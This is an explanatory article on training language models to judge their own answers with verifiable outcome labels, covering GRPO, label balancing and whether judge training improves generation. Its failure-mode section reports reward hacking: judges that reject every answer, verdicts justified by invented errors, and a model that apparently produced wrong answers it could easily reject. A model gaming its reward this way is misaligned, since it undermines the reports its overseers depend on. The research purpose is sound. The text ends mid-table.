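# Training language models to judge their own answers with verifiable labels, and whether it improves generation

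## What does it mean to train a model to judge its own answers?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write an answer to a problem, and it can also read an answer, its own or another model's, and judge whether it is correct. Training has mostly aimed at writing answers. More recently, several research groups have also trained models to judge them, usually on mathematics and programming problems, because a short program can check whether those answers are right. This training is meant to make the model a better judge, but it may also make the model better at solving problems, even when it isn't asked to judge anything. Most of the direct evidence on whether it does dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small by current standards.

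### Four programs and three tests

Suppose we ask a language model to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. We sample four answers with some randomness and get these programs.

- Program A throws out duplicates, sorts what remains and returns the second number from the top.
- Program B sorts the list and returns the second number from the top, duplicates and all.
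- Program C walks through the list once and keeps track of the two largest distinct numbers so far, both starting at zero.
- Program D deletes every copy of the largest number and returns the largest of the rest.

We then run three tests. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2; the list 5, 5, 4 should give 4; the list −1, −2, −3 should give −2. A and D pass all three. B returns 5 on the list with the repeated 5. C returns 0 on the negative list, because no negative number is greater than the value C starts with.

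The model that writes programs is the *generator*, and each program it writes is a *candidate*. The test suite is the *checker*, and its decision, correct or incorrect, is the *outcome label*. In mathematics, the checker usually just compares the final answer with a known one. Either way, the label records only the result. If the tests left out the negative list, program C would count as correct. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) points out the same weakness in school mathematics, where some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning and are labelled correct. The alternative is to grade every step of the reasoning. *Trust but Verify!* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that step-by-step labels take a great deal of human labour, which is much of the appeal of outcome labels.

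Then take the tests away. Someone who asks a chatbot for this function rarely has three test cases ready, and someone with an open mathematical question has no answer key. This is where a *judge* comes in. It reads the problem and a candidate, usually writes out some reasoning, and ends with a *verdict*. Faced with program B, a good judge would try a list whose largest number appears twice, see the wrong result and reject the program. The judge can be the same model as the generator with a different prompt. (Papers often write "verifier" for the judge and for the checker alike, although a checker has access to the truth and a judge has to do without it.)

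The usual measure of a generator is *pass@1*, the share of problems it solves with a single sampled answer. Researchers estimate it by sampling several answers per problem and averaging the share that are correct. On this problem, two of the four answers are correct, so the estimate is 50%.

### Rewards that a program can compute

Most of the recent work trains models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The model produces several outputs for the same input, a checker scores each one, and a parameter update makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. This cycle repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly published training recipe. *Tulu 3* kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model, which is trained to approximate human preferences, with a verification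 function.

*DéjàQ* (2026) gives the standard objective. Training maximises the average of r(x, y) − β·D, where x is the problem, y is the output, and r is 1 if the checker accepts the output and 0 otherwise. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

The output in this recipe doesn't have to be a solution. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of it. In *generation training*, the model sees a problem, and the reward is 1 when its answer matches the reference. In *judge-only training*, the model sees a problem and a candidate answer, and the reward is 1 when its verdict matches the candidate's outcome label. Program B is labeled incorrect, so a model in judge-only training earns the full reward for rejecting it and nothing for calling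 it correct, however persuasive its reasoning. The model is never rewarded for writing a working function. *Combined training* uses both rewards on one model.

The verdicts so far have been *pointwise*, meaning that the judge assesses each candidate alone. A *pairwise* judge sees two candidates side by side and picks the better one, but outcome labels don't always determine which one is better. Of the six possible pairs among the four programs, four contain one right and one wrong program. In the other two, A with D and B with C, both programs have the same label, so the labels supply no correct choice. A pairwise judge also cannot report that both candidates are wrong, which a pointwise judge can do by rejecting each.

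A *preference label* records that a person or a model preferred one answer to another, so pairs are the natural format for preferences. The label does not show that the preferred answer is correct.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The case for judges rests partly on the old intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid takes many attempts but checking a finished grid is trivial. Cobbe and colleagues likewise call verification "a simpler task than generation in general". The programs above show one way this is true, since a judge can reject B after finding a single list it gets wrong, while a generator has to write a function that gets every list right.

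But confirming A is harder than rejecting B, because A is correct only if no list breaks it, and three successful tries do not prove that. How easy an answer is to check therefore depends on whether it is correct, and on the task. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) divides the *generation-verification gap*, the tendency of models to verify outputs better than they produce them, into three kinds. A computational gap, as in sudoku, is based on the distinction in computer science between finding a solution and checking one. A factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition, so a model may fail to name the capital of France but still agree that it is Paris. An aesthetic gap arises when, for example, a reader can recognise great prose but cannot write it.

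The evidence mostly fits the expectation that judging helps more when checking an answer takes less computation than finding one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that judging helped most on sudoku, the logic problem 3SAT, and competition and school mathematics. It helped less on matrix multiplication, where checking a product mostly means multiplying again, and on specialised knowledge questions, where a judge needs about the same knowledge as a solver.

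That last result seems to conflict with an experiment by Davidson and colleagues, who taught eight models invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. The difference is probably due in part to timing, since in most of these models the gap between verifying and producing closed again with enough training on the fact. It may also depend on where the wrong answers come from. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, and they note that the choice matters because a model can dismiss "Banana" as the French capital far more easily than "London".

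A model's own mistakes tend to be hard for it to catch, because they are the wrong answers it found most plausible. If a model overlooks repeated numbers when it writes a program, it may well overlook them again when it judges that program. Lu and colleagues found something like this among 21 post-trained models (post-training turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant). Judging gave the smallest gains when the models judged their own answers and the largest when they judged answers from unrelated model families. Judges also accepted wrong answers more readily when the model that wrote them was more similar to the judge.

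Small gains of this kind have two less damning explanations. The first is that some models already check themselves while solving, which leaves less for a separate check to add. A search for phrases such as "let me check" found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 model family. The second is that some errors are hard for any model to detect. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that strong generators make errors that are harder to detect than those of weak ones, whichever model is judging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult open-ended mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own responses. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's responses, so Gemini's errors may simply have been hard to detect.

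*Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closest to separating these effects, though it uses questions about medical images rather than mathematics or code. Its analysis looks only at wrong answers and adjusts for how lenient each judge is overall and how easy each generator's errors are to accept. For all six judges, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. So even if checking is generally easier than solving, a model may be poor at checking its own work. Outcome labels are useful here because they come from outside the model and do not share its blind spots.

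### Three ways for a judge to raise quality

If training teaches a model to judge answers well, its own answers can improve in three ways. Papers do not always distinguish between them.

The most direct use of a judge is *choosing* among sampled answers. Suppose the generator writes four programs, A to D, only A and D work, and the user gets a random pick from those the judge accepts. If the judge accepts only A and D, the user always gets a working program, even though the generator has not improved. If it also accepts B, the pick works two times in three. Lu and colleagues define *verifier gain* as the share of accepted candidates that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. In the second case, that is 67% − 50%, or about 17 percentage points. A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero. Choosing takes extra computation on every use, and it cannot help when all the candidates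 are wrong.

*Rewarding* happens earlier, during training. If nobody has written tests for a set of programming problems, a judge can score the generator's programs instead, and the generator trains on those scores. Its pass@1 may rise, and no judge runs when a user asks a question. But any gain comes from rewarding the generator's programs, so the judge could be an entirely different model.

*Transfer*, the surprising route, is a rise in pass@1 caused by judge training itself, with no separate judging step at test time. After practising judging answers, the model more often gets a new problem right on its first attempt. It can still check its work within that attempt. For example, a model that stops partway through its reasoning to consider what happens if the largest number repeats, then fixes its program, has still produced one sampled answer. A gain from calling the model again to grade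 the result, or from voting among several answers, doesn't count as transfer.

Results from Chen and colleagues show how easily these can be confused. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for 1,000 steps on judging alone. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it then scored 54.6% with single answers, 55.2% with a majority vote among sampled answers, and 56.4% when its own verdicts also counted in the vote. The gain from 55.2% to 56.4% comes from using the verdicts to choose among answers. Only the single-answer score of 54.6% is relevant to transfer, and it has to be compared with the same model's score before the training.

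Some evidence suggests that training a model to judge answers could also improve the answers it generates. Zhou and colleagues found that models that solve problems well generally also judge well, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. But a correlation across models does not show that training one skill improves the other.

### Earlier work, 2021 to 2024

Early work mostly used judges to choose among sampled solutions. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI sampled 100 solutions to each training problem in a set of school mathematics questions, labelled them by final answer alone, and trained a judge to output the probability that a solution was correct. At test time, they sampled 100 new solutions per problem and returned the one the judge ranked highest. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times the size. The generator and judge were separate models, so the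 question of whether learning to judge improves generation did not arise. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator on a model's own correct solutions and a judge on both its correct and incorrect ones, over several rounds. The judge was trained on pairs of solutions with a method designed for preferences, but a checker decided which solution in each pair was better. When the judge was also tested as a generator, it got worse at solving problems after a small number of training updates, even as it got better at choosing solutions. This is early but weak evidence against the idea that learning to judge improves generation, because the judge never wrote a verdict. It scored a solution by how likely it was to generate that solution, so training it to judge directly changed the probabilities it generates from.

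Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, then trained judges to write out their reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No" on whether a solution was correct. In one example, a solution overlooks the word "each" in a problem about the price of two streaming services. A conventional judge, which outputs only a score, gave it 0.999 out of 1, while the judge that reasoned in writing gave it 0.0015. Using such a judge to choose among a fixed generator's answers raised the share of school mathematics problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Zhang and colleagues also reported that adding judging examples to a generator's training data improved its solving, but they measured whether at least one of many sampled answers was correct. The four programs above already score 100% by that measure, although their pass@1 is 50%, so the result does not establish transfer from judging to generation.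 The judges learned by imitating written explanations, and the researchers left reinforcement learning on the verdicts to future work.

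## How is a judge trained on outcome labels?

In judge-only training, the reward depends only on the verdict, so most of the work is choosing which candidate answers to give the judge. Chen and colleagues' procedure is a good example to follow step by step because the model judges only answers it has just written. They ran it on Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### One step of judge-only training

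A training step starts with 128 mathematics problems. The current model writes eight answers to each, which makes 1,024 candidates. Suppose one problem asks how many positive divisors 60 has. The right answer is 12. Five of the eight answers give 12, two give 10 because they leave out 1 and 60, and one reaches the length limit before giving a result.

The checker compares every final answer with the reference answer and records an outcome label. The next task is to cut the 1,024 candidates down to 128, by these rules:

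- Malformed and overlong candidates go, along with any that lack a single final answer. That removes the eighth answer about 60.
- If the model got a problem wrong all eight times, the whole problem goes. Chen and colleagues argue that such problems are usually beyond the model's current ability and give it little to learn from.
- The remaining candidates have to come from many different problems, so that a handful of problems can't dominate the batch.
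- Half of the final 128 are correct and half are incorrect.

The last rule keeps a judge from earning a high reward by giving every answer the same verdict. A model's answers are usually mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later. If 90% of the candidates in a batch were wrong, a judge could reject them all without reading them and still get an average reward of 0.9. If half were wrong, it would get 0.5, the same as guessing at random.

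The model then receives a problem and one candidate answer, such as the question about 60 with the answer 10, and judges whether the answer is correct. It judges each candidate eight times, writing out some reasoning before each verdict. A program compares each verdict with the label, and an update makes the rewarded outputs more probable. The next step uses new problems, with candidate answers written by the updated model.

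Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps. Their training set has about 17,000 problems, so each problem came up seven or eight times on average, with new answers each time.

This procedure does more sampling than generation training. With the same settings, generation training samples 1,024 answers per step and learns from them directly, while judge-only training samples 1,024 answers and then another 1,024 judgments. So when Chen and colleagues compare the two after 1,000 steps each, the number of updates is equal, but judge-only training has sampled about twice as many outputs. (The difference in computing cost could be larger or smaller than that, because the outputs differ in length.)

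### Where the labels come from

In mathematics, the checker compares two answers and must recognize when they are the same number written differently, such as 1/2, 0.5 and 3/6. Chen and colleagues used problems from *DAPO* (2025), an openly published recipe for reinforcement learning that avoids this difficulty by making every answer an integer. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c, so an answer of (3 + √5)/2 became 10. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) instead uses a program named math-verify, which tests whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent.

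For code, the checker is a set of unit tests (small automatic tests of a single function), and these tests need checking first. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, started with 774 Java programming tasks and removed 52. In 20 of these, the benchmark's reference solution failed the tests. In another 26, an empty function or one that only returned a fixed value, such as 0, could pass. The last six had tests that gave different results on repeated runs. Even after this kind of screening, tests can still miss bugs.

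Database queries need another method, because two queries can look different and still return the same rows. In *JUDGESQL*, Bai, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge for queries in SQL, the standard database language. For each question, they sampled 16 candidate queries, ran them and a reference query on the database, and grouped them by result. The group whose result matches the reference is correct, and every other group represents a different wrong reading of the question.

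Bai and colleagues' judge compares queries in pairs, so they matched queries from the correct group with queries from the wrong groups, using each wrong group at most once. If nine of the 16 queries are correct and the other seven fall into three wrong groups, the question yields three pairs. This prevents a common mistake from producing many nearly identical training pairs.

The SQL judge also receives the result each query returned, so it only has to decide which result answers the question, without predicting what each query would do. The judges that Crupi and colleagues trained had to decide from the program text alone.

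### From eight verdicts to an update

Chen and colleagues turn rewards into updates with *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The idea is to score each output against the others that the model wrote for the same input. If output i earns the reward r_i, its *advantage* is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the output more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

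If six of the eight judgments of the answer 10 correctly reject it and two accept it, the rewards are six ones and two zeros, so μ is 0.75 and σ is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each right verdict gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433, about +0.58, and each wrong verdict gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433, about −1.73. Wrong verdicts are rarer here, so the update pushes against each one three times as hard as it pushes for each right one. If only two of the eight verdicts had been right, each right one would get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

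Another rule limits how much one batch can change the model. In *DAPO*, once a token (a word or word fragment) has become 28% more probable or 20% less probable than before, the update stops pushing it further in that direction. Chen and colleagues adopted the same kind of limit, which allows larger increases than decreases.

The standard deviation, σ, also determines how much the model learns from a group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards the update equals σ times the contrast between the average right output and the average wrong one. With k right outputs in a group of G, σ is √(k(G − k))/G. It is largest, at 0.5, when the group splits evenly. When all the outputs are right or all are wrong, σ is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

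As a judge improves, more of its training is wasted on unanimous groups unless the candidates get harder. Bay and Yearick give the chance that a group of G outputs is unanimous as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single output is right. With eight outputs per group, fewer than 1% of groups are unanimous if the judge has a 50% chance of being right about a candidate. That rises to 43% when the chance is 90% and 66% when it is 95%. *DAPO* deals with this by sampling extra groups and discarding the unanimous ones until the batch is full.

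The formula also provides no training signal for a mistake that the judge never catches. If all eight judgments accept the incorrect answer 10, all eight rewards are 0, and the update does nothing to correct them. Reinforcement learning can make a judge detect an error more often, but only if the judge already detects it some of the time.

### What happens to the reasoning

This training rewards the judge only for its verdict, not for its written reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* describes an outcome version of GRPO in which every token of an output gets the same advantage, which here depends only on the verdict. Suppose one of the six judgments that rejected the answer 10 listed all twelve divisors of 60, while another rejected it because the number of divisors must be odd, which is false for 60. Every token in both judgments gets an advantage of +0.58.

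Over many problems, the sound method should still earn more reward, because counting divisors leads to correct verdicts more reliably than a false rule does. But the signal is noisier than in generation training, because a guessed verdict has an even chance of being right, whereas a guessed integer answer is nearly always wrong. Bad reasoning therefore earns the reward fairly often, and it takes many samples to distinguish it from good reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, but that requires a second model to do the scoring, so outcome labels alone are no longer enough.

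### Which candidates the judge reads

Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, trained a judge with the same kind of reward but a very different set of candidates. Two models each wrote eight answers to 113,000 mathematics problems with known answers. One was the model they meant to train, a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion parameters) that had already learned from worked examples of reasoning. The other was MiMo-7B RL, a smaller model from Xiaomi. From the 16 candidates for each problem, they kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones. They favoured problems of middling difficulty, which some attempts solved and others did not. The judge read only the final write-up of each solution. They trained it for 145 steps with a batch size of 256, again with eight judgments per candidate.

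This method balances labels within each problem, while Chen and colleagues balance them across the whole batch. They also discard problems the model never solves but keep those it always solves, so an easy problem can supply only correct candidates. In principle, a judge could then do better than chance by guessing how hard a problem is, without reading the answer. Balancing within each problem prevents this, because the problem alone then carries no information about the label. Problems with mixed results also tend to have wrong answers that are nearly correct, which is why Duo and colleagues preferred them. Programs B and C are wrong in this way, since they work on most lists.

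The candidates can come from the model being trained or from other models. A model that will later check its own work needs practice on its own mistakes, which are the ones it is most inclined to accept. This is a reason to use its own candidates, as Chen and colleagues did. Candidates from other models bring in a wider range of errors, and they help when the model makes too few errors to fill half a batch. Duo and colleagues used both sources. Crupi and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from each of five small models, two of which they also trained as judges.

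It also matters whether the candidates are fresh or fixed. Chen and colleagues have the current model write new ones at every step, while Duo and colleagues collected theirs before training. For combined training, there is evidence that fresh candidates work better. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on programming problems, rewarding both correct programs and accurate judgments. One version judged programs it had written at the same step, and the other judged programs the model had written before training. When each version used its own judgments to choose among its programs, the one trained on fresh candidates did better on all three benchmarks.

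Judge-only training may instead favor fixed candidates. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) agrees that fresh candidates suit combined training, but found that fixed ones worked better when the model trained only on critiques of answers. This is possibly because generation training keeps changing the model's mistakes, so old candidates no longer reflect them, whereas judge-only training should change the model's answers less. That would explain why judge-only training doesn't need fresh candidates, but not why they should do worse. Two experiments are weak evidence, and Chen and colleagues got their results with fresh candidates.

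At least one developer has made self-judging part of the training of a general reasoning model. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a judging phase that starts only when the generator stops improving. In this phase, the model judges what it has just produced, with an emphasis on hard cases.

### How much of the solution the judge sees

Reasoning models usually write a long stretch of exploratory thinking and then a short, clean solution. Duo and colleagues showed the judge only the solution because they expected the exploration to distract it. Leaving out the exploration also makes the judge's input much shorter, since their starting model averaged about 22,600 tokens per answer across five mathematics benchmarks, presumably nearly all of them exploration. But a clean solution can omit the step where the model made its mistake.

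Chen and colleagues also drop the reasoning trace and keep the problem, the answer and the label. They call the remaining part of the response a "final prediction" in one place and a "solution" in others, so it isn't clear how much working the judge is shown. This greatly affects the task. If the problem is to count the divisors of 60, a judge shown a list of ten divisors can check it and find that 1 and 60 are missing, but a judge shown only the number 10 has to solve the problem itself and then compare answers. If judge-only training mostly uses bare answers like this, it would be less surprising for it to make a model better at solving.

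In work on coding agents, which are models that carry out long software tasks with many actions, the judge tends instead to assess the whole trajectory, meaning the record of what the agent did. The judge in *SWE-Critix* (2026) is one example.

### One candidate or two

Chen and colleagues' procedure also works for a pairwise judge, except that the reward has to cover two candidates. Bai and colleagues give the judge pairs of one right and one wrong query, and it earns a reward of 1 if it picks the right one and puts its reasoning and answer in the required format. Every pair appears in both orders, so a judge that always prefers the first query is right exactly half the time.

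Singh and colleagues trained a judge that reads two programs side by side but gives each its own score from 1 to 10. They rescale each score to a value v between 0 and 1 and compare it with a label y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. If v is within 0.2 of y, the program contributes 1 − |v − y| to the reward. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The reward for the pair is the average of the two contributions. Suppose the judge gives a correct program 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.3. The first contributes 0.9 and the second contributes 0 because its score is too far from the label, so the reward is 0.45. If the judge had given the incorrect program 0.1, the reward would have been 0.9. The cutoff is meant to stop the judge from giving every program a safe middling score.

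This design can also use pairs in which both programs are correct. The judge earns the full reward on A and D by giving both the top score. Singh and colleagues train on such pairs but leave out pairs like B and C, where both programs are wrong, because training on them can lead the generator to write obviously bad programs that are easy to judge.

They also changed the update. The judge gives one judgment per pair instead of eight, so there is no group of judgments on the same input to compare. They subtract the average reward over all the pairs from each reward, and they no longer divide by σ. Using one judgment per pair allows a greater variety of comparisons for the same amount of sampling, but the baseline no longer adjusts for how hard each pair is.

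### Training on the labels directly

A judge can be trained on outcome labels with supervised learning as well as reinforcement learning. In supervised training, each example contains a problem, a candidate answer and the correct verdict, and the update raises the probability of that verdict without requiring the model to sample anything.

Crupi and colleagues trained four small models as judges this way, using 19,484 candidate programs for 504 tasks. The models had between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Each input contained a description of the function, its first line and a candidate program. The output was a single token, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, with no reasoning. The usual loss in this kind of training is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the right token. If program B is incorrect and the judge gives "0" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If that probability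 is only 0.2, the loss is 1.61 and the correction is stronger. The models went through the data five times, and the researchers kept whichever version did best on a separate set of tasks.

The probability of the output token also serves as a measure of confidence, and Crupi and colleagues found that more confident verdicts were more often right. They also tried training the judges to output an explanation drawn from the test run, such as the error type and the line where it occurred, but this brought no significant benefit. They did not balance the labels, and about 70% of the training programs were incorrect. After training, all four judges rejected more of the correct programs than before, as one would expect if the judges had picked up the imbalance.

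The main advantage of supervised training is that it corrects the judge on every example. If the judge confidently labels program B correct when it is not, supervised training makes a large update against that verdict, while GRPO makes no update because all eight sampled verdicts are wrong. The main disadvantage is that outcome labels supply only the verdict, so a judge that is supposed to reason first needs reasoning to imitate from another source.

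The text a judge is trained to reproduce usually comes from a stronger model. *Dockerless* (2026), a method for judging changes to existing software, has a teacher model explore the code and reach a verdict. It then keeps only the transcripts whose verdict agrees with the unit tests, limits the ratio of incorrect to correct examples, and trains the judge to reproduce the full text. The filter is meant to keep the judge from learning from verdicts that are right by luck, but it checks only the verdict, so transcripts with poor reasoning and a correct verdict still get through. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because its reward also depends only on the verdict.

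A judge trained to imitate reasoning can also fail at test time. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains a judge on feedback that the same model wrote with the reference solution in view. During training, the judge always continues from this kind of feedback, but at test time it has to continue from its own text. Once that text drifts from what the judge imitated, it has to continue from text unlike any it was trained on. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model practises on its own text from the start.

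Bai and colleagues compared the methods with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as the judge. On pairs of queries from a model of the same size, the untrained judge picked the right query 71.3% of the time. Supervised training on the verdicts alone raised this to 80.1%, and GRPO alone raised it to 79.0%. A short supervised warm-up followed by GRPO did best, at 82.6%. For the warm-up, GPT-4o was shown the right choice for 200 pairs and wrote explanations, and Bai and colleagues discarded any that contradicted the label. The combination was also best on queries from three other generators. Supervised training alone and GRPO alone were close throughout, and GRPO was ahead for one generator. These results cover one judge on one kind of task, but they fit how the two methods work. A little imitation gives the judge a usable way of reasoning, and GRPO can then use the outcome labels to reinforce the judge's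 own attempts that lead to the right verdict. *SWE-Critix* also combines supervised training with reinforcement learning.

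## How can this training go wrong?

A judge's reward depends on a single right-or-wrong verdict, and a model can often earn it without judging well. It can lean towards the more common verdict, guess, or write answers that are easy to judge. The outcome labels may also be wrong, in which case training rewards wrong verdicts.

### The same verdict for every answer

If 80% of the candidates are wrong, a judge that rejects everything earns an average reward of 0.8. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) observed this problem in *Critique to Verify*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models to write a critique of a solution and end it with "True" or "False". When about 75% of the candidates were wrong, the model quickly shifted towards answering "False" to everything. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong candidates solved the problem.

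*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* explains where the pull comes from. Let a be the share of candidates that are correct, P₁ the chance that the judge accepts a correct one, and P₂ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. A right verdict earns 0.7 in this method, so the average reward is

0.7 × [a·P₁ + (1 − a)·P₂]

From one training step to the next, the judge mostly trades P₁ against P₂. If it rejects more readily, it catches more wrong answers but also throws out more right ones. This increases its expected reward whenever a is below one half. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, a was about 0.1 early in training and only about 0.45 late in training, so training favoured rejection throughout.

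One remedy is to give a larger reward for right verdicts on the rarer kind of candidate. If a is the fraction of candidates that are correct, the reward becomes 0.35/a for accepting a correct candidate and 0.35/(1 − a) for rejecting a wrong one. When 20% of candidates are correct, these rewards are 1.75 and 0.4375. A judge that always answers "incorrect" then averages 0.8 × 0.4375 = 0.35, the same as a judge that always answers "correct" (0.2 × 1.75) or one that flips a coin. A perfect judge averages 0.7.

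The other remedy is to filter the candidates. The researchers keep one correct and one incorrect answer per problem, chosen at random, and drop any problem whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. With combined training on Qwen2.5-7B, judging accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks was 74.9% with random sampling, 77.4% with reweighting and 78.6% with the filter. Accuracy at solving problems followed the same order, at 57.3%, 58.0% and 59.3%. Balance alone may not explain the filter's lead over reweighting, because the filter also removes problems that the model always or never solves.

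Reweighting can also fail because normalizing rewards within a group can cancel the weight. In Chen and colleagues' procedure, the eight judgments in a group all concern the same candidate, so they would all have the same weight w, and every reward would be either w or 0. The mean μ and standard deviation σ would both be proportional to w, so the advantage, (r − μ)/σ, would be the same as without the weight. Reweighting has an effect in the second-order rollout method because that method puts critiques and answers in the same group, where the relative sizes of their rewards matter. Balanced sampling works with either kind of group.

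Unequal rewards are useful for training a stricter judge. In another experiment, the researchers gave a reward of 0.8 for rejecting a wrong answer and 0.6 for accepting a right one. If the judge thinks an answer has probability q of being correct, it now does best to accept only when 0.6q is greater than 0.8(1 − q), so q must be above about 57% instead of 50%. As expected, a larger share of the answers this judge accepted were correct, but it also rejected more correct answers. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

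### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Balancing the labels doesn't stop a judge from earning rewards by guessing. If a judge properly checks 40% of the candidates and guesses on the other 60%, it gets half of its guesses right. That makes 40% + 30% = 70% of its verdicts correct, so three out of every seven rewarded verdicts are guesses.

Guesses mostly add noise, but invented reasons are harder to train away. A judge may correctly decide that an answer is wrong, perhaps because it solved the problem again and got a different result, but then cite an error that isn't there. It gets the full reward every time it does this, so more samples won't help. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this weakness in judges of mathematical proofs, which could get full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if the flaws they cited were made up.

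Judges often seem to reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Yang and colleagues had a small model write critiques with the reference solution in view and kept only those with the right verdict. In samples of 30, human reviewers found the content accurate in only 77% to 80% of the critiques. A judge without the reference solution would probably do worse. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges read arguments by other models. Depending on the debate format, reviewers classed 30% to 75% of a weak judge's correct rejections as "lucky", meaning that the judge had rejected a wrong answer without doing the work needed to justify that.

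*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* tests a critique by its usefulness. The model receives the problem, the original answer and the critique, and writes n revised answers. If k of them are correct, the critique earns an extra reward of

- 0.7 × k/n if its verdict was "incorrect"
- 0.1 × k/n if its verdict was "correct"

A critique earns the usual 0.7 for a right verdict, plus another 0.7 if the model then revises its answer correctly. Suppose the question is how many divisors 60 has, and the candidate answer is 10. One critique lists all twelve divisors and notes that the answer left out 1 and 60. The model revises its answer to 12, and the critique earns 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Another critique rejects 10 because it wrongly assumes that the number of divisors must be odd. If the model then changes its answer to 11, this critique earns only the 0.7 for its verdict.

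To save computation, the researchers used a single revision per critique. This still improved Qwen2.5-7B at both judging and solving on MATH500, in both judge-only and combined training. However, a bad critique can get undeserved credit if the model ignores it and solves the problem afresh.

The formula can also reward a wrong rejection, because the bonus for rejecting an answer depends on whether the revised answer is correct, not on whether the rejection was right. Suppose the judge rejects the correct answer 12, and the model keeps 12 as its answer when it revises. The critique gets nothing for its verdict but still gets the 0.7 bonus. Accepting 12 would have earned 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, so wrongly rejecting it lowers the reward by only 0.1. Giving the bonus only for right verdicts would fix this.

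Other remedies check the critique directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* trains a second judge to decide whether the errors named in a critique exist and whether they justify the score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a model to compare the judge's stated errors with experts' annotations. The judge gets 1 for a full match, 0.75 for a partial match, 0.5 for a poor match and 0 for a wrong verdict, so it still gets some reward for correctly rejecting a proof for the wrong reasons. These methods suit proofs, which have no final answer to compare, but they need expert annotations, whereas scoring revisions needs only the checker.

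### When the model writes what it judges

A model that judges its own answers can make judging easier by writing worse answers. This happened in the second-order rollout experiments when Qwen2.5-7B was trained only as a judge but wrote fresh candidate answers throughout training. The model started to produce wrong answers and then rejected everything. That explains why fixed candidates worked better than fresh ones in the judge-only training.

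The researchers describe these wrong answers as deliberate, but the training updated the model only on its critiques, so no wrong answer directly earned a reward. The decline may have started by accident, because judge training changes the same parameters that the model uses to solve problems and could make its answers worse. Rejecting everything would then earn more reward, and further training would reinforce this behavior. Either way, rejecting everything works only when most candidates are wrong. Chen and colleagues' balanced batches remove that incentive, which may be why fresh candidates worked for them.

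Combined training offers some protection because a wrong answer earns no generation reward, but Singh and colleagues found that this isn't always enough. If training included pairs in which both programs are wrong, the judge could earn the full reward on them by giving both programs the lowest score, and the generator could collapse into writing empty programs. They therefore leave out these pairs, so the judge earns nothing when the generator writes only empty programs. The drawback is that the judge gets no practice on problems where every attempt failed.

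The same judge could also hedge, which is what the cutoff in its reward is meant to prevent. As a formula, the reward for a pair is

r = ½ × Σ 1[|vᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ 0.2] × (1 − |vᵢ − yᵢ|)

where vᵢ is the rescaled score for program i and yᵢ is its label. The term 1[…] is the cutoff, or threshold. It equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose program A is correct and program B is incorrect. If the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the reward is 0.9 with or without the threshold. If the judge gives both programs 0.5, the reward without the threshold is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. With the threshold, neither program counts and the reward is 0.

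| Score for A (correct) | Score for B (incorrect) | Reward without threshold | Reward with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
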